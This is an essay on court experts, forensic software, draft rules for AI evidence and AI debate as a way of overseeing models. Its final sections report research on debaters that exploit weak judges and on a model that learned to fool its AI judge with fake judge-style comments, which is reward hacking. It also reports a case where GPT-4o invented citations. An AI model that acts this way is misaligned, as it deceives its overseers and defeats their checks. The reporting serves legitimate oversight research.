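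Cecil and Willging found that judges often recruited experts through personal and professional acquaintances, as Jones did through his cousin. Acquaintances can vouch for a scientist's competence and manners, but they are also likely to share the scientist's training and opinions.

Screening for neutrality can also bias the choice. Pointer's selectors turned away everyone who had studied implants, and in Oregon most of the local rheumatologists were ineligible because they had publicly stated their views on the evidence. When most experts in a field have reached a conclusion, a court that accepts only the uncommitted will exclude many of the people who know the subject best. The remaining candidates need time to learn the literature, which partly explains why the national panel took so long. Commercial ties narrow the choice further. One panel member joked that many of the 200 people in his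 or her faculty would lose their jobs if they could not take grants from drug and device companies.

The law professor Keith Findley, quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, thinks it is dangerous to assume that a court-appointed expert will be truly neutral. The breast implant cases support him, but they do not show that the parties' experts are better. A scientist who has to explain a $500 conference grant is still far more independent than a witness chosen and paid by one side.

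### Do jurors defer too much?

The drafters of Rule 706 acknowledged the complaint that court-appointed experts acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility". Judges' recollections suggest that these experts do have great influence. Cecil and Willging collected accounts of a dozen jury trials, and in nine of them the judge thought the court's expert had dominated. In a set of asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's doctor about whether disease was present 13 times out of 16.

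Experiments have found less deference to court-appointed experts. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial, and 540 of them deliberated. The researchers varied whether the expert was appointed by the court or called by a party, whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced, and whether it covered lie-detector results or the typical psychological effects of rape. Jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than the party's expert, but those who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when the court had appointed the expert.

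Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, presented mock jurors with a lawsuit over injuries from a car accident. Some heard only the two sides' medical experts, and others also heard one appointed by the court. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when the expert favoured a corporate defendant. This exception suggests that jurors do not simply obey the court's expert, but it is hardly reassuring, since defendants in injury cases are often companies and the medical evidence is no weaker when they are.

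The results of the two experiments differ partly because the court's expert had a different role in each. Brekke's jurors heard one expert testify on a general subject. Cooper and Hall's jurors heard two doctors contradict each other and then a third, the court's expert, agree with one of them, which is closer to how judges use Rule 706. Following the third doctor was reasonable, for the same reason that a judge who thinks both sides are equally likely to be right should follow a neutral expert.

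A more worrying possibility is that a neutral expert makes jurors less attentive to the quality of the evidence, and there are some signs of this. One is the weaker response to content in Brekke's experiment. In another experiment, on eyewitness evidence, an expert appointed by the court made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in general, while an expert called by the defence made them somewhat more sensitive to the conditions that make an identification unreliable. Opposing experts increased both scepticism and sensitivity the most. Jurors may listen less critically when they haven't been told that the witness has an opponent.

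Not telling jurors that the court appointed the expert would reduce any undue influence, but they would then not know that this witness, unlike the others, has no client. The judges Cecil and Willging interviewed disagreed about what to do. Two had disclosed the appointment and told jurors not to give the expert extra weight because of it. This seems a poor compromise, since independence from the parties is a good reason to give a witness somewhat more weight.

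### Who checks the court's expert?

Parties can look for mistakes in a neutral expert's work only if they know what the expert told the court. Rule 706 gives them the expert's findings and a right to cross-examine. How much they can check a technical adviser's work depends on the judge. In one case that Cecil and Willging describe, an expert sat beside the judge through a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks. The parties had consented, but neither man told them what he had said, so an error in those conversations could have decided the case without anyone being able to answer it. Another judge consulted an expert in private but kept a record and disclosed it, which gave the parties a chance to reply with little added burden.

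Thorough checking can also upset the experts. Pointer ruled that the parties could ask for the panel's notes, though he limited what they could see and use. Some members were shocked, and one complained that "science was not served by this adversarial proceeding". The panel's lawyer warned that no scientist would volunteer again, but all four members said they would consider serving in future, perhaps on different conditions. Hooper and colleagues recommend explaining the conditions of service before an expert accepts.

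The parties' own experts remain the best check on a court-appointed expert, because a lawyer cannot tell that a panel has misread a study unless another specialist points it out. Rule 706 therefore preserves each side's right to call its own experts, and Hand's proposal would work badly without a similar right. The need is greater in criminal cases, where a mistake can send someone to prison. *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts*, an article on an American evidence scholar who wanted to end the use of experts hired by each side, concludes that court-appointed experts may suit civil and family disputes better than criminal trials.

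### Recent American appointments

The breast implant panels did not start a trend. Hooper and colleagues advised judges to reserve panels for extraordinary cases, though they thought a single neutral expert in one key discipline could help in many others. Most later appointments have been of single experts, and many have concerned money. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, reports that Richard Posner, sitting as a trial judge, nominated him as a neutral expert on damages in two patent cases in 2012 and 2013. One was between Apple and Motorola, and Sidak served in the other. In March 2013 John Gleeson, a federal judge in New York, nominated a neutral economist to advise on whether to approve a settlement. *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706*, from a guide to bankruptcy practice, reports that bankruptcy courts increasingly use court-appointed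 experts.

Sidak argues that courts should appoint experts much more often, though he has an interest in the matter because he has served as one. Damages are still a sensible place to start. Opposing economists often give figures that are far apart, so a neutral figure is useful even when it is only roughly right. The parties in such cases can also usually afford to pay for the expert.

### Joint experts and concurrent evidence

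England went further than the United States in limiting the parties' control over experts. Lord Woolf, a senior judge, concluded in his 1996 review of civil justice that the parties' experts had made litigation slow, expensive and partisan. Under the civil procedure rules that followed in 1999, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client, and a judge can order the parties to use a single joint expert. Each side may send this expert instructions, copied to the other side, and ask written questions about the report.

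A joint expert costs less than two experts and does not work for just one side. But if the report is wrong, the losing side may have nobody who can explain why. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), a defendant disputed a joint report on how much care an injured claimant needed. Lord Woolf held in the Court of Appeal that a joint report was a first step, and that a party with good reasons for wanting more could obtain its own report. Judges usually weigh the cost of another report against the amount at stake. A joint expert is therefore much better suited to valuing a damaged car than to determining the cause of a child's brain injury.

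A government evaluation in 2001 found that joint experts appeared to be working well and had probably contributed to earlier settlements. This is evidence that joint experts save time and argument, but only weak evidence about their accuracy, because parties may settle after a mistaken report as readily as after a correct one, and perhaps more readily if neither has an expert who could spot the mistake.

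Concurrent evidence, which lawyers nickname "hot-tubbing", keeps both experts and changes how the court hears them. The usual procedure has several steps:

1. Each expert writes a report.
2. The experts meet without the lawyers and list the points on which they agree and disagree, with reasons.
3. The judge and the parties turn the disagreements into an agenda.
4. The experts take the oath together, and the judge asks each of them about the first item.
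5. They comment on each other's answers and may question each other directly.
6. The lawyers ask their own questions before the judge moves to the next item.

In the garage case, the judge would ask both engineers how fast salt moves through cracked concrete. If the supplier's engineer said that eight years was long enough for the salt to even out, the owner's engineer could immediately ask for the measurements behind that claim. Under the ordinary procedure, a lawyer would have to think of the question, and the other engineer might not testify until days later. An expert may also be more careful in front of someone who knows the subject. A lawyer in the breast implant litigation thought that the parties' experts, when they spoke before the national panel, made admissions they would not normally have made.

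Evaluations of concurrent evidence have been favourable but weak. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, studied its own use of the method in 2005, and most of its members said it made conflicting evidence easier to compare. In England, Hazel Genn assessed a pilot scheme that began in Manchester in 2010. The judges, lawyers and experts she consulted said the method saved time and improved the evidence, but only a few cases had reached trial. In 2013 English judges gained explicit authority to use the method, and a 2016 review for the Civil Justice Council recommended wider use.

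These studies mostly record the opinions of people who had chosen to try the method. Judges may like it because they feel they understand the dispute better, but a fluent expert can create that feeling without being right. The Australian legal scholar Gary Edmond has criticised judges for promoting concurrent evidence with little proof that it makes experts less partisan or decisions more accurate. A researcher could test the effect on accuracy by showing some judges a recorded discussion and others the same experts under ordinary cross-examination, with a flaw planted in one expert's work. There seems to be no such experiment with judges.

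The method also needs a judge who can run the discussion, so courts use it almost entirely in trials without a jury. It favors experts who argue well in public, and a junior specialist may hesitate to contradict a famous one. The parties still choose the experts, so they can still shop for ones who agree with them.

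## When the expert is a machine

Cross-examination and concurrent evidence both depend on a witness who can answer questions. Software now produces some of the opinions that courts hear, such as which face in a database resembles the one on a security camera, or whose DNA is on a gun. A lawyer cannot ask a program why it discounted a piece of data. If the result is wrong, the error may lie in the code or in the data the developers used, and the witness may only have loaded a file and printed the answer.

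Software is also easier to test than a person, because anyone with a copy can run it on thousands of samples whose true answers they know, far more than a human expert would agree to be tested on. Whether this helps a court depends on who gets a copy and what they test it on. Courts have been arguing about these questions for more than a decade in cases involving software that interprets DNA mixtures.

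### What the DNA software calculates

A forensic laboratory examines about twenty locations where a short stretch of DNA repeats a varying number of times. Everyone inherits two versions, or alleles, at each location, one from each parent. An analyst can read them directly if the sample contains plenty of DNA from one person. But a gun may carry traces from several people, some of whom left only a few cells. Their alleles then overlap, and some go undetected.

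Analysts used to interpret such mixtures by eye, and often disagreed. Probabilistic genotyping software, of which STRmix and TrueAllele are the best-known American examples, considers the combinations of people who could have produced the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of this mixture if the suspect contributed) ÷ (chance of this mixture if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead)

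Suppose a DNA mixture from two people contains alleles 12, 14 and 16 at one location. The victim, who certainly contributed, has 12 and 14, and the suspect has 12 and 16. If the suspect was the other contributor, the probability of finding these three alleles is 1. If someone else was, that person must have a 16 together with a 12, a 14 or another 16. If each of these alleles has a frequency of 10 per cent in the population, 5 per cent of people fit, and the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Ten independent locations like this one would give a ratio of about 10 trillion.

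Now suppose that the second person left very little DNA and that the suspect has 16 and 17. The laboratory found no 17, so the prosecution has to argue that it was there but went undetected. The ratio then depends on how often the program assumes this happens:

| Assumed chance that an allele goes undetected | Likelihood ratio at this location | Ratio over five such locations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
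| 5% | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 98 |
| 50% | 4 | 1,024 |

A ratio below 1 favours the suspect. On the first assumption, the mixture is about 3,600 times as likely if the suspect did not contribute to it, while on the last, the same mixture is about 1,000 times as likely if the suspect did.

Real programs estimate these chances from laboratory data and also use the strength of each allele's signal, but their developers have made different modelling choices. The analyst usually makes a modelling choice too, by telling the program how many people contributed DNA. The programs' results tend to be similar when there is plenty of DNA and to differ when there is little.

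In 2023 the legal scholar William Thompson described a federal criminal case in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA evidence. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not having contributed. TrueAllele also favoured that conclusion, but with a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to differences in modelling, in the threshold for counting a signal as real and in the estimated share of DNA from each person. A juror who heard only one result would have had no reason to suspect that the other program's was so different.

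Courts can mistake even a correct likelihood ratio for the probability that the suspect contributed to the sample, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio also does not normally account for laboratory mistakes. If a mix-up would implicate the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, the evidence cannot be worth more than about 10,000 to 1, even if the program reports a higher ratio.

### Source code or test results

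Defence lawyers have often asked to see a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Companies usually reply that the code is a trade secret and that tests are a better guide to accuracy. A Pennsylvania appeal court accepted this argument about TrueAllele in 2012. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered the company to let a defendant's experts examine the code under a confidentiality order. The company had objected that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through the code's roughly 170,000 lines.

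Reading the code can reveal faults that tests have missed. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York, ordered the city's laboratory to give the defence the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence's expert, Nathan Adams, found that under certain conditions the program dropped some DNA locations from the calculation, which the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference, and it soon switched to another program, STRmix. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, had confirmed that a coding error in STRmix affected results in 60 cases.

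Tests can measure how often a program gives misleading results. If its likelihood ratios are accurate, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. Researchers can check this by mixing volunteers' DNA and comparing each mixture with the profiles of people who did not contribute. This is easy for a ratio of 1,000, but directly checking a ratio in the tens of millions would take many millions of comparisons. The test mixtures must also resemble the sample in the case.

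Both limits mattered in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. According to STRmix, the DNA mixture on it was 49 million times as likely if he had contributed as if he had not, and he would have supplied about 7 per cent of the DNA. The president's science advisers had concluded in 2016 that such programs were reliable for mixtures of three people only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2021, citing a study in which STRmix wrongly favoured including a person in only about 1 per cent of comparisons with known non-contributors, usually with a low likelihood ratio.

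That result supports admitting the program's output, since few forensic methods have comparable tests behind them. It is much weaker support for the figure of 49 million. More independent testing would also help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, reviewed the interpretation of DNA mixtures and found too little public data for outsiders to assess its reliability.

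A court should want both a program's code and tests of its accuracy, but if it can have only one, good tests are more useful. Marston had an explanation for why lying raises blood pressure, and firearms examiners can explain how a barrel marks a bullet, but neither explanation shows how often the method fails.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

A qualified analyst usually presents DNA software results, so Rule 702 already applies to them, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives an example in the committee's May 2026 report of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party might also avoid calling a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate computer output. The hearsay rule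 generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, but the committee thinks it probably does not cover software, since the rule's purpose is to make the absent person available for cross-examination.

The committee decided not to change Rule 702, which it had only just amended, and drafted a new Rule 707. Under the version released for public comment in August 2025, quoted by Law360, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same opinion from a witness would have to meet them. The draft exempted "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted eight to one to publish it, with the Department of Justice voting against.

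The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, which conflicted:

- **Timing.** A few commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already receiving AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.
- **Scope.** Most thought "machine-generated" far too broad.
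- **Standards.** In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one witness objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of algorithms, and wanted separate standards for machines.
- **Side effects.** In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the foundation, a conservative legal group, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence.
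- **Experts.** Some wanted to require an expert in every case. Others thought that unbiased tests could establish reliability without one.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. It now covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof.

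In its draft note, the committee suggests that a judge examine whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. The judge should also ask whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opponent has access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, but an expert may overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low.

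The committee is right to accept tests in place of an explanation, because an opaque system with a measured error rate provides better evidence than testimony from an examiner with an untested theory. But the tests must cover the version that produced the evidence. A developer may update a commercial AI system every few weeks, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on the same afternoon.

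A bigger weakness is that the expert who explained the system to the judge need not testify at trial, so jurors could receive the machine's conclusion with nobody to question. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, raised this in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee acknowledges the problem in its note and suggests that opponents could present contrary data, experts or inconsistent outputs, and that judges should consider warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. A warning may achieve little, since mock jurors mostly ignored cautious wording from firearms examiners. A simpler remedy would be to require the expert to appear at trial if the opponent asks.

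### The October 2026 meeting and after

The committee did not publish the redraft for comment. It decided to consult technical experts first, and met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel, which dealt with the separate problem of deepfakes. These are fabricated recordings or images that a party offers as genuine, so the dispute is over authenticity rather than the reliability of an opinion. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

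The committee has a working draft on deepfakes too, Rule 901(c). A party alleging that AI was used to fabricate an item would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it was. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge, though that figure leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa reports that one judge's answer revealed a Texas case in which prosecutors had obtained an indictment on an informant's fabricated recording, though nobody has established that AI produced it.

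The project has since lost momentum, and Rule 707 remains a draft. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even before the Boston meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

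Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that judges would exclude them unless an exception applied. He notes in his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. His change would deal well with that testimony but would help less with a serious diagnostic program, because most hearsay exceptions rest on reasons for trusting people. A judge could admit the program's output under the general exception for trustworthy statements, but would then need much the same test results that Rule 707 would require.

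### Human experts who use AI

Neither proposal is aimed at an expert who uses AI to write a report and then testifies in person. Rule 702 covers that expert, and the opposing lawyer can question him or her. But the expert may be defending reasoning that he or she did not do.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while drafting, and that it had apparently turned his reminders to add citations into invented references. He stood by his conclusions. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one, finding that the errors had destroyed his credibility.

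If AI invents an article, a lay court can catch the mistake because anyone can search for the title. But AI may also influence which facts an expert emphasises or how the expert weighs them, and the court cannot look that up. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes how the English Family Court faced this problem in *Cornwall Council v M* (2026). An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, had used Microsoft Copilot to generate a parenting assessment, assessments of members of the wider family who might care for the child, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the work much weight. When a report is discredited in such a case, the court lacks the independent view it wanted, and the child has to wait for another.

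In early November 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that experts should have to disclose when AI has produced or informed a significant part of a report. Joanna Smith, the High Court judge who co-chaired the group, expects the declaration to describe the method and confirm that using AI was appropriate, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She advised experts to start disclosing immediately and to tell the solicitors who instruct them beforehand. She sees the main risk as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

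Disclosure would tell the opposing lawyer what to ask about, and an expert who knows the questions are coming may check the work more carefully. But an expert who has read about the social worker's report has a reason to play down how much AI contributed. Experts may also misjudge how much AI influenced them, as they misjudge their own drift towards the side that hires them. And a court that does not know which tool an expert used cannot find out how often that tool makes mistakes. The recommendation concerns civil claims, and family courts have their own rules on experts, so it would not by itself have applied to the Cornwall case.

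## AI debate: a lay judge and two stronger systems

An expert who lets AI write a report may be unable to tell whether the report is right. Companies that build AI have the same problem on a larger scale, because they train their models partly on ratings from people or other models, and this works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, much as opposing experts do in a trial. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

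### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. A debate has four steps:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each system states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things.

One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The systems train by debating copies of themselves, and afterward they can answer questions without a debate.

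Irving and his co-authors give the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the points the two systems dispute, not everything that could be said about the two places.

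A short debate can also settle a question that would take the judge years of work. Suppose a system claims to have counted all the prime numbers up to 1,048,576, and its opponent thinks the total is wrong. The system must then state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The system splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Each extra round doubles the range the judge can cover:

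numbers covered = 2 to the power of the number of rounds

Forty rounds would cover about a trillion numbers. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though some might take an astronomically long time.

The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The prime count shows why this might be true. A debater who lies about the total must also give a false count for one half of the range, then one quarter, and so on down to a single number that anyone can check. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment whether the claim also holds for ordinary arguments in front of human judges.

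They compare debate to legal argument and point out two differences. A party's expert testifies for the side that hired them, whereas a debater may choose which answer to defend. A debater also needs to find only one flaw to win, even if the opponent made several arguments. That rule suits proofs better than cases built from many weak pieces of evidence, such as the one Robert Joiner's experts made about PCBs. For such cases, they suggest that each debater state a level of confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

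### Arguments too long to check

The prime count works because the opponent can find the half with the mistake, but this is not always possible. For example, a dishonest system might claim that a number several hundred digits long is prime because it has no factors below a certain value and none above it, when the number is actually the product of two large primes. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so one of the two statements must be false. To say which one, the opponent would need to know roughly where the factors lie, and nobody has publicly shown how to find the factors of such a large number. The honest system can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest system could also say about a long but sound argument.

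Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. They had people debate physics questions and found that a debater with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that an opponent could not briefly refute.

Spot checks help very little. Suppose an argument with 1,000 steps is either entirely sound or contains one false step, and the judge thinks these equally likely. If the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the judge would have to check about 890 steps. A court can deal with such an argument by ruling against the party with the burden of proof, but an AI supervisor that rejected every argument too long to check would also lose the sound ones.

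Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a form of debate in which an honest system can win without doing much more computation than its opponent. Their result assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors about its parts do not change the conclusion. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the protocol avoids the problem for questions that break down in this stable way. A proof that fails if one step is wrong does not obviously belong to that class.

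### The first experiments

The 2018 proposal included a test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two programs took turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge identified 88.9 per cent.

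Many later experiments with people and language models used questions about short stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran longer debates between people who had read the story, with judges who had not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies.

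Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models also helped judges who could not see the story, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges did better when the debaters had trained to win debates. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge had not read. Lawyers do the same for jurors when they produce a document, but this helps little when jurors can see the evidence and do not understand it.

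### People judging AI debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether a factual claim about the disease was true and then did one of two things. Some questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides, and others questioned a single copy that argued for a side chosen at random. Then they judged the claim again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

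| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for the sceptics.

The consultancy results show how much influence an unopposed expert can have. When the figures that Rahman and colleagues report are combined, participants ended with the right answer 84 per cent of the time if the consultant argued for it, but only 37 per cent if the consultant argued against it. In 140 sessions, a participant began with the right answer and met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and in about half of those sessions the participant changed their mind.

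Consultancy also left people overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person chose which of two statements was true. In the main experiment, people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

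The 16-point rise overstates how well debate worked, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 92 members, too few to show that its 57.6 per cent is better than guessing or than the other group's 48.8 per cent. Adding a further group, who read the debates before discussing them with other people, gives better evidence. Across the debate group and this further group, more than 200 people in all, 61.3 per cent chose correctly after reading a debate, which is clearly better than chance.

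A supervisor who is right six times in ten is still not much use, but 74 per cent of the judges who said they were at least 75 per cent confident were right. A company could act on the confident verdicts and examine the rest more closely.

### When the judge is a weaker AI

People are too slow and expensive to judge all the answers a model produces in training, so companies would want AI judges for most of the work. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The models had probably already learned many of the facts, so the debates added little new information and could lead them to abandon correct answers.

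Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when debate works. In their experiments, one AI model wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its answer with no critic. The researchers scored judges on recognising both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

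The researchers also examined how judges reached their correct verdicts, and counted how often they had done their own checking instead of relying on what the debaters told them:

| Debaters | Judge | Gain in score from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
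| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1 point (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two of the five pairs, the judge often summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. These judges deferred to the critic instead of learning from it, although it was no better at recognising wrong answers than they were. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

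Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected hardly any more right ones. They became more sensitive to whether an answer was right, whereas Levett and Kovera found that mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical in general. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs where debate helped, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts stayed the same after the two sides replied to each other.

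### Panels of judges

A debater trained to win may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this danger judge hacking. They showed in a 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues summarise, that dishonest debaters can win if the judge's errors are systematic, and they argued that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

A panel's diversity matters more than its size. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 71 per cent. If a shared misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 per cent and their mistakes are otherwise independent, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 29 per cent. A panel of seven copies that always make the same mistakes is exactly as accurate as one copy.

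Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of AI models. Groups of people who read a debate and then voted, with confident votes counting for more, improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. Voting did not significantly improve the AI panels' results, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

When seven copies of one AI model discussed a debate they were judging, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels made up of different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Requiring a panel of copies to agree lowered its accuracy from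 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

### Training by debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when debaters do. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its final answer correct. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

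Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. It began adding comments to its solutions, written to look like the judge's remarks. It did this in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which mattered more because a company that doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

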